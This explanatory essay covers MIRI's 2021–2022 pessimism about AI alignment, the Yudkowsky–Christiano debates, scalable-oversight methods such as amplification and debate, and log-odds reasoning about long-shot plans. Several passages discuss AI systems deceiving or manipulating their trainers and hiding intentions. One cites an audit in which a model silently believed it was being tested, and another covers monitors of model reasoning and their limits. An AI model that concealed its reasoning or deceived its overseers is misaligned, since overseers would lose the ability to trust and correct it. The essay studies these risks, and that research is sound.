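# MIRI's pessimism of 2021–2022 and the debate over using AI to solve alignment

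## The people, the documents and the plans in dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that studies how to prevent AI systems that are smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. Between September 2021 and April 2022 its leaders, above all its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, said in public that humanity would very probably fail at this. In the same months they rejected the idea of having AI systems do much of the safety research, which some researchers at the large AI companies were starting to favour.

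Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Some people use "alignment" for something very demanding, such as an exact match between an AI's goals and human values. Yudkowsky thought the field was not on course to meet even a much lower standard. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anyone at all survives.

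### MIRI before 2021

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After examining this assumption properly, Yudkowsky concluded that it was completely wrong, and around 2003 he turned MIRI towards alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 they began working on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of systems that have goals and make decisions. In 2017 they started a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it private.

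Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director and a senior researcher, had hoped the 2017 programme would find new foundations for AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment used to train today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. He was unsure why. The team might have executed it badly, the domain might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Slow progress was part of the trouble, because Soares thought the whole field was working to a deadline that his group was moving too slowly to meet. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it had no settled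 plan to put before donors.

Despite the setback, Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen, and this was on record nine months before the conversations that made their pessimism well known. MIRI's staff did not all work from the same assumptions. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, spent much of 2020 surveying the leading proposals in prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with current machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence.

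### The order of events

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions about AGI from invited guests in an online chat room. The software hid the guests' identities even from him and MIRI, and he asked them to write only their own views. One guest, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, chose to use his name. MIRI (2021) published a lightly edited and partly redacted transcript on 11 November. When a guest asked how he would redirect other people's research, Yudkowsky first replied that he did not know, and he called the position "incredibly grim".

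In MIRI's transcript, several guests responded to the pessimism by proposing ways AI could help. One suggested confining AI to well-specified problems, with human supervisors who understand why each action is good before they approve it. A guest then proposed making those supervisors smarter by giving them AI support on every task that people could already check. Someone also suggested that people might check an AI's arguments and proofs without having to produce them. In Omohundro's scheme, automated theorem provers would supply safety proofs, and hardware would not run any AI program that lacked one. Yudkowsky accepted none of these proposals as a solution.

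That same week he began a longer series of written dialogues with researchers who disagreed with him. MIRI's index dates them from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, deliberately leaving them raw. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, another listing of the series, includes among the participants Richard Ngo at OpenAI, Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Paul Christiano, who also took part, worked at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

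Ngo and Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of alignment and soon turned to what MIRI calls a pivotal act, a single use of an aligned AI that would be enough to stop anyone else from building a fatal one. They also discussed corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating its operators. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about pace. Christiano expected existing technology to scale up steadily and rather predictably over decades, while Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive by surprise and to become powerful enough to save or destroy the world very soon afterwards. MIRI (2021) published the first of their exchanges on 22 November. Soares talked separately with Yudkowsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and tried to sharpen Ngo's criticisms. Shah and Yudkowsky talked in November. MIRI's *February 2022 newsletter* (2022) announced the release of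 the last four dialogues, and MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) appeared on the institute's blog on 2 March. Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah were due to take readers' questions the same day.

In a note attached to the dialogues, Yudkowsky asked readers to write that he had sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021, rather than call it his "main scenario", because readers can observe the conversation but can only guess what he was thinking. Following this request makes his views harder to summarize, but it is useful here because he was answering particular people with particular proposals.

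On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, the rationality community's discussion site, whose title presented "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that survival had become so unlikely that people should aim for small improvements in the odds. The date and title caused confusion. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger explained that the title was a joke, as was the closing answer, which half-pretends that the rest of the essay is a joke too. Bensinger added that a high estimate of doom is not a strategy, and makes even less sense as MIRI's policy.

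After the chat logs, the debate continued in numbered lists. Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons for pessimism on 5 June in *AGI ruin*, which he described as a poorly organised series of rants. Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It begins with nineteen points of agreement, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. A longer list of disagreements follows, "mostly stated without argument" by his own description. Several concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems so that each generation speeds up the next, and how much AI could help people with alignment before that process becomes dangerous.

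### What AI-assisted alignment meant at the time

AI-assisted alignment is any plan in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. Suppose a team wants a better way to train models to be honest. Without AI help, its members think of an approach, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result. With AI help, a language model might draft a hundred approaches, and other models might look for flaws in each. A researcher then reads the approaches that remain and picks one, a model writes the code, and the researcher decides whether the result is good enough to use on the next, more capable system.

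The people therefore have to judge work they could not have produced and perhaps could not assess alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise such work. By 2021 the best-known of these methods were about three years old.

Iterated amplification came from OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that no single person can perform or evaluate, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The method gives a person, H, several copies of a model, X. H splits the question into smaller ones, such as how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. The copies of X answer these, and H combines the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. Together, H and the copies form a system, written Amplify(X), that should do somewhat better than X alone.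 The developers then train X to reproduce the system's answers, give the improved X back to H, and repeat.

At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns next. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. To save human time, the developers also train a second model to predict how H splits questions and merges answers, and use it in place of H for most of the training.

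In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, rather than a real-world task like transit planning. They replaced the person with a hand-written program that split each question correctly. X learned all five almost as fast as a model trained directly on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that adds a safeguard, in which the person and the current model together inspect the new model at intervals while it trains.

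Debate, also from OpenAI, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge picks the system that said the most useful true things, and training rewards each system only for winning. In their example, about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey every argument about every destination, because two strong opponents pick out the one line of argument that decides the question. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim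 that Irving and colleagues state openly and treat as a matter for experiment.

They also gave a mathematical analogy for what a weak judge might be able to settle. The judge is a program that can run only quick checks, whose number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If a machine proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the range grows to NP, the problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Each further round of claim and counterclaim extends the range again. With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

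For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In the paper's one experiment, two systems argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues left it to later work to test debates in ordinary language with human judges.

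*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a related method, recursive reward modeling. Developers train an agent on the user's feedback, then use it to help the user evaluate a more capable agent, and repeat the process. For example, a person who wants an AI to write a fantasy novel would otherwise have to read every draft in full to grade it. With this method, agents already trained on simpler tasks help assess the drafts.

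These are all ways of training and supervising a model, but they don't specify what the model is for. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a use in March 2022. He borrowed the business term "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing, to describe an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research on more capable systems. People would only have to build this one system, which could then help them find the rest of the solution. Leike thought it need not be smarter than the best human experts, have access to the open internet, or reveal everything it knows, provided it sometimes said something helpful. To make it trustworthy enough, he looked to recursive reward modeling and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique of training a model on people's ratings of its output.

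Leike thought that a shortage of researchers was the main thing slowing the field, and that automation could let organisations turn computing power into alignment progress. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas drawn from a future language model, and then the best of 1,000,000. His proposal came six months after Yudkowsky's chat with the anonymous guests, so Yudkowsky was not replying to him there. OpenAI adopted a plan along these lines in August 2022.

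## How low MIRI put the odds, and on what grounds

Leike thought alignment research was mainly short of researchers, but Yudkowsky had told his guests in the September 2021 chat that more funding just produced more low-quality work. He gave them no figure for humanity's chances. He said he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only hope for a miracle and prepare to use it. He meant a surprise that shows his model of the problem to be wrong in a helpful way.

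### Why Yudkowsky called the obstacle technical

A guest asked whether the outlook was grim for technical reasons or because people could not coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that the reasons were technical. He said that even if the developers cooperated far better than they did, a handful of projects could not stop somebody else from building a fatal AGI between three months and two years later. A handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. An aligned AGI might be able to stop the others, but he thought that aligning one powerful enough would take longer than the time available.

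To the guest, this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since humanity could agree not to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, and he did not believe Earth would ever do that. So when he called the problem technical, he was assuming that governments would do rather little. Someone who expects more of governments can accept everything he said about the engineering and still think that politics could prevent the disaster. Christiano comes close to this position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that it would be very hard to get the world to delay building powerful AI, and that a policy such as restricting access to powerful computers would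 be an unusual success by historical standards. But he thinks such a success is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is.

When the transcript came out, Yudkowsky qualified his pessimism about coordination. The researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky wrote that some leading people at DeepMind and at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had recently founded, seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

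Researchers earn status and salaries by publishing, he said in the chat, and each step from a quiet internal result to a released model uses up some of the time the whole field has left. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries within small groups without losing pay or promotion. An alignment breakthrough would take time to apply, he argued, and a team that had published all its earlier steps would not have that time. But he thought secrecy would save nobody unless the technical breakthrough came. He was equally doubtful about one guest's suggestion of stirring up public fear of AI. That might delay AI by three months or two years, he said, but he asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end of it.

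Yudkowsky thought the technical difficulty lay in getting from a weak system that people can correct to a strong one that they have to trust. He gave the guests an example from arithmetic. Suppose developers train a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in some special contexts, and then make it much more capable without retraining it. The general methods it uses for arithmetic everywhere else will also grow stronger and eventually lead it to answer 4 in those contexts too, despite the special training.

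A rule against manipulating people can take the place of the false sum in this example. Developers can only train this rule into an AI that is too weak to fool them, because they have to recognise a manipulative action before they can penalise it. A far more capable version, searching for whatever achieves its goals, would find kinds of manipulation that no person can detect. Yudkowsky doubted that the early training would cover those. The developers could not correct the mistake with more training, because the AI would already have killed them.

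One guest found this implausible, thinking that a system that follows human requests at simple levels would not suddenly change at a powerful one, and that its designers would see signs beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that hiding what it is doing is a useful strategy for a very smart system with almost any goal. Christiano disputes a different part of the argument. He writes that nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI requires one big leap from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually rises. This makes each step smaller, but at some step a system will first be able to get away with deceiving its trainers, and nobody can fully rehearse that moment. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first try that really counts, but he denies that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before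 it.

MIRI's leaders also thought time was fairly short. The published transcript opens with remarks by Soares, who put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. He recalled that fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers. He said nearly all of those barriers had since been overcome, and the ones people could still name were intangible. He knew of no project that was about to reach AGI, but he would not have been shocked to hear of one, and he thought such news might come in two years or in twenty.

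### The verdict on the field

Another guest asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth. "Very grim," he said. He thought almost everybody was avoiding the central hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless for a superintelligent system. He said their papers taught him nothing he could not have told them beforehand. He blamed this on people wanting to know, when they choose a project, that it will succeed and yield a publication, which he thought ruled out real research from the start. Apart from a few exceptions, he saw "a vast desert" of work that was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

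Christiano agrees with much of this. He accepts that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, that people drift towards whatever is most tractable, and that relatively few researchers work effectively on the problems that matter most for human survival. He also agrees that no current plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of trial and revision.

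The two men disagree about what follows from this. Yudkowsky said that if the field kept gaining the ability to align AI at its present rate for N more years, and then faced the AGI that arrived after those N years, everybody would die very quickly. This conclusion depends on the rate staying near its present level, and AI-assisted alignment is meant to change that rate. His low opinion of the field therefore does not count against having AI systems do the research. If anything, it makes a new source of researchers more attractive, and he needed separate arguments to reject the idea.

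A guest told Yudkowsky that he was underrating small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about how much time was left and how hard the whole task was. He expected people to end up with a pile of papers about small problems and a completely inscrutable model that would kill everyone if they gave it more computing power. The guest replied that no amount of computing power would make GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, do that. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3, the 2020 version, did not get better when it had more computing power to work with. He therefore expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does. The leading systems of 2026 nevertheless developed from language models. They have since gained this property, because they reason in writing before they answer and do better with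 more computing power for that reasoning.

He made few exceptions, and most were backhanded. He said Christiano was "trying to have real foundational ideas", and that they were all wrong, but that with another ten people like him something might go right. He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off without giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so. He also thought people at MIRI had produced some useful ideas, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which an AI picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

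Yudkowsky was harsher on Christiano in his April 2022 essay, where he gave Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" no chance of working in real life before DeepMind destroyed the world. Christiano had co-written the papers on both amplification and debate, so this judgment covered the best-developed proposals for using AI to supervise AI. Yudkowsky made it in a single sentence and gave no argument for it. He also criticized his own institute, writing that MIRI had failed to solve alignment but at least knew it had failed.

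### Olah's work, then and now

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the other partial exception. He works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Yudkowsky told the guests that Olah was on a path towards something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when the dangerous system arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in layer 47 but not to tell anyone whether the system was plotting to kill them.

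In April he turned this into a short story. Someone at DeepMind uses Olah's methods on a system that has been training for twenty days and warns, very speculatively, that it might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't plan to deceive them. The warning is uncertain and other companies are close behind, so the managers carry on, and the troublesome signal soon disappears. He was forecasting both how much the tools will be able to detect and what managers will do with a warning.

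Researchers have since made progress on detection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it works, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

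This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up the audit findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

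Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities substantially during 2026. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. This proved difficult to do completely, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

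Lindsey says the change is partly because people can learn less and less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

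Yudkowsky was right to doubt that a full understanding of large models would come quickly. He was too pessimistic about partial understanding, because "the model thinks this is a test" is much nearer to the answer he wanted than a pattern in layer 47. Christiano thought interpretability was a hard problem and that many people were unreasonably optimistic about it, but in 2022 he criticised Yudkowsky for making confident claims about a field he mostly did not know. The audit is a poor guide to how a company's managers would act on the warning in Yudkowsky's story, because finding that a model silently suspects a test is much less alarming than finding that it plans to deceive its operators.

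### Whose odds these were

In the April essay, Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances would take them only "from 0% to 0%", so he proposed measuring progress in log odds, a scale on which doubling a tiny chance still registers. He recalled fighting hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%. In the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger warned readers not to take the zero literally. He wrote that Yudkowsky's posts are all fairly colloquial, that this one was no more exaggerated than usual, and that apart from the two jokes it honestly stated what Yudkowsky believed.

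Bensinger then went through what "MIRI's new strategy" might mean. He said that a plurality of the research leadership, weighted by each person's say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success very low and would run the organisation accordingly, but that not everyone on the research team put the chance below 5%. MIRI would not require its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity. It had not given up on reducing the risk and was open to becoming more hopeful if things improved. Its researchers chose their own directions and did not need approval from Yudkowsky or Soares.

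Bensinger also didn't think the leaders' pessimism was very new. In 2014, before Soares became executive director, the *Financial Times* reported that he gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, though Bensinger noted that this was the newspaper's paraphrase. Soares's estimate later rose into double digits for a time, after a conference in Puerto Rico where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of the key people understood less than he had thought.

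Bensinger cited a survey he had run in May 2021 to show that the staff did not all agree. For one question, five MIRI researchers had estimated how likely it is that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Their answers were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%. Such outcomes include human extinction, but also a future in which people survive and lose most of what they might have had. Yudkowsky's standard for success was much lower, so the five answers may overstate how pessimistic the staff were by that standard.

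Even so, the range is wide. An answer of 70% implies odds of avoiding the loss 21 times as high as an answer of 98% does. Only two of the five put the chance of avoiding it below 5%. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, and Bensinger noted that the five who replied might be much more pessimistic or much more optimistic than the rest. He did not think views at MIRI had changed greatly in the year since.

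The five were much more pessimistic than the rest of the field. Bensinger had sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Their median answer to the same question was 30% and their mean about 40%, compared with 70% and 80% for the five at MIRI. A separate question asked about the same loss occurring because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%.

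The field was also less worried than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one in this separate question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) did so.

All of these numbers are rough. One respondent who gave 96% would have said about 85% if the question had left out disasters that the deployers did not care to prevent. Another gave 50% but would have said 15% on a narrower reading. A different survey from the same period got a median of 10%, even though it asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, which should have produced higher answers. Five years later, the field's estimates were still far below those of MIRI's leaders. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median of 25%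 for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### What MIRI's failure is evidence of

Soares had written in 2020 that MIRI's main research programme had largely failed, and Yudkowsky often wrote as someone who had tried the problem and found out how hard it was. Christiano thinks this experience is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. He argues that society has spent very little total effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He also doesn't think MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility is much reason to call corrigibility unworkable. He concludes that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is, that it may be very hard, and that they may well fail even if it is easy.

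A calculation with invented numbers shows why the inference is weak. Suppose a group of MIRI's size would always fail at a nearly impossible problem, and would fail nine times out of ten at a problem that a large field could solve in a few decades. Learning that the group failed then multiplies the odds that the problem is nearly impossible by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 53%. The failure is strong evidence only if MIRI would probably have solved the easier kind of problem.

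Christiano also sees no sign that Yudkowsky has special knowledge of how research progresses. Yudkowsky makes many concrete claims about what progress is realistic to expect, but Christiano does not think they rest on the history of science, familiarity with working academic disciplines or research experience. Christiano considers it relevant that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

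Yudkowsky also cited his own successes. He told the guests in 2021 that as early as 2008 he had expected superintelligent systems to solve protein folding, that some people had disputed this, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had then solved it while far below superintelligence. This counts in favour of his judgement about what AI can do, but it has little bearing on how fast a community of scientists can work through a hard problem, which is what Christiano was disputing.

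The most important objection for AI-assisted alignment is Christiano's view that Yudkowsky wrongly infers "research on this technique will not help" from "this technique does not immediately solve the problem". A line of research can succeed if any version of it works, and later researchers can look for that version, so a flaw in one version does not show that all of them fail. A better critique would address the strongest existing proposals, which in his view Yudkowsky had not done, and then ask whether people could fix the flaws as they learn more. Christiano also notices that Yudkowsky readily allows that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, even if nobody can yet say how, but gives future researchers much less credit for finding some way to prevent it.

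This makes a chance near zero very hard to defend, because it requires confidence that every version anyone might try in the years remaining will fail. It does not make the optimistic answer right, since people can say "some version will work" about any idea and keep saying it until time runs out. The five MIRI answers from 2021, three of them at or below 70%, fit Christiano's description of the evidence better than the April essay does.

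Bensinger gave a somewhat different account of the leaders' reasoning in another 2022 comment, though he had not checked it with them. As he understood it, Yudkowsky and Soares thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly for the time they expected to have. On this account, their pessimism depends more on how soon AGI arrives than on whether alignment is solvable, so Christiano's point about MIRI's small size is a weaker objection to it.

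Bensinger also granted that few people were trying to solve the problem. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, and much of the field could then move to whichever went best. MIRI would favour research that was unlikely to succeed but would really help if it did, over research that looked more promising but relied on the problem being easier than MIRI believed.

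## What the dignity rule says about a plan that will probably fail

When survival is very unlikely, every plan will probably fail, so probable failure is no basis for choosing which to drop. In his April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky proposed the dignity rule for choosing among such plans. He did not apply it to AI-assisted alignment there, but that approach does better under the rule than his opinion of the field would suggest.

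### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean a contribution to humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are

L = log₂(p/(1 − p))

Doubling the odds always adds exactly one to L, and this unit is the bit. A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log odds. How much survival one bit buys depends heavily on the starting point:

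| Chance before | Log odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 40% | −0.58 | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

These figures follow what Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve, which plots humanity's chance of survival against the quality of its efforts. The curve looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. If the chance of survival is plotted as log odds instead, the S becomes a straight line, so the same improvement adds the same number of bits anywhere on it.

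One reader of the essay suggested why the curve might have this shape. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold, and that the actual quality varies by luck around its expected level, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution. Equal improvements in the expected level then add equal amounts to the log odds, wherever the threshold is.

Christiano commented under the essay that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims but liked valuing actions by log odds. He imagined Yudkowsky putting the risk of doom at 99% and himself putting it at 20% before researchers had a spectacular success on a problem both men considered incredibly important. Christiano's estimate might then fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Christiano's estimate would halve and Yudkowsky's would barely change, but their log odds of survival would rise by similar amounts, about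 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 bits for Yudkowsky. The two men could roughly agree on how much the research helped and still disagree about how much danger remained.

Maximising the average log odds of survival can favour the worse plan when the outcome is uncertain. Another reader compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log odds are lower (−8.3 bits against −7.6). Yudkowsky replied that people should aim for absolute probability in the long run, and use log odds to guide short-term choices while the chances are still very low. For a plan that may work or fail, it is therefore safer to calculate the overall chance of survival first and then convert it to bits.

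### A plan with one chance in a hundred

The essay doesn't apply the rule to a specific plan, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving without AI-assisted alignment, and AI-assisted alignment has a 1% chance of working regardless of whether other efforts succeed. Humanity dies only if everything fails, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The chance of survival rises from 1% to 1.99%, so a plan with a 99% chance of failing roughly doubles humanity's odds, a gain of about one bit.

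The gain depends on how the plan's chance compares with the chance humanity already has. The same plan would add only 0.03 bits if humanity already had a 50% chance, but about 3.5 bits if it had a 0.1% chance. So by this measure, an independent long shot is worth more to someone who is more pessimistic about everything else.

Real plans depend on some of the same conditions, which reduces the gain from trying several. AI-assisted alignment might work only if the leading companies slow down to use the results, and other plans may need the same slowdown. The plans will then tend to succeed or fail together.

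A plan can also do damage. In the example, AI-assisted alignment would leave people worse off only if it destroyed humanity's entire 1% chance from other sources. If the plan had only a 0.1% chance of working, it would do net harm if it destroyed more than about a tenth of that 1%. By Yudkowsky's measure, an unlikely plan is worth pursuing unless its chance of success is close to zero, it does enough harm to cancel the gain, or it takes people and money from something better. As an example of the last case, Bensinger wrote in the discussion under the essay that he thought it would be silly to concentrate on an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of greatly improving the future when others had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

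Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would die with even more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic tried "some hopeless alignment scheme" that looked about 0.1% likely to work. When a reader asked about enhancing human intelligence, he answered that he didn't think there was time but favoured starting anyway. The same reader had suggested last-ditch measures such as propaganda and an indefinite halt to semiconductor supplies. Yudkowsky objected that this meant doing something bad and then almost certainly dying anyway. He preferred desperate plans that "don't explode when the passes fail".

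Enhanced people and AI systems could both become better alignment researchers than today's. Yudkowsky favoured starting on human enhancement even though he expected it to come too late, so to be consistent he needed an objection to AI-assisted alignment other than its low odds of success.

### Assumptions made for comfort

Other parts of the essay support long shots much less. Yudkowsky rejects the argument of an imagined questioner who wants to act as if a clever scheme for saving the world will work, because otherwise everyone is dead. He thinks the worlds that survive are ones where people kept facing their real situation until a miracle came, and had the resources and good sense to use it. According to MIRI's account of his position, no specific miracle seemed likely enough to focus on.

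Yudkowsky also thinks people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, decide that it would doom them, and assume it away as well. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.16% chance of being real. Yudkowsky writes that if there were ever a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

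*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes the rule as a choice between changing one's beliefs and changing one's goal. A person who can't stay motivated by a nearly hopeless goal might start to believe that survival is likely. Inferences from that false belief lead to other false beliefs, bad predictions about AI, and silly decisions. Aiming to raise the log odds of survival instead changes the goal without changing the person's beliefs, so it should distort decisions less.

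Some versions of AI-assisted alignment would break this rule. One is a company's plan to keep building stronger systems on the assumption that AI will solve the safety problem along the way. The plan depends on AI becoming useful before it becomes dangerous, on people being able to check its work, and on having enough time to apply it. If each of these has a one-in-five chance and they are independent, the plan has a 0.8% chance of working, and a company that took success for granted would be unprepared for the much more likely failure.

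A researcher can accept the same gloomy figures and still work on the plan without breaking the rule. Raising just one of the three chances from 20% to 40% doubles the whole plan's chance of success to 1.6%, and the researcher doesn't have to pretend that the other two will turn out well.

Jeffrey Ladish defends this kind of work in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game. Ladish thinks his strategy differs from Yudkowsky's only in the attitude behind it. He warns against conditioning on "comfortable improbabilities", but distinguishes them from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any viable plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to start on one of them even if the others probably won't come together in time.

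A commenter on Ladish's post answered that card players can know their outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who believe they have found the only way out may ruin other ways that they never noticed. The commenter added that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. The 1% baseline in the earlier example has to include these unnoticed ways of surviving, which are easy to forget when estimating how much harm a plan could do.

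### From 40% to nothing

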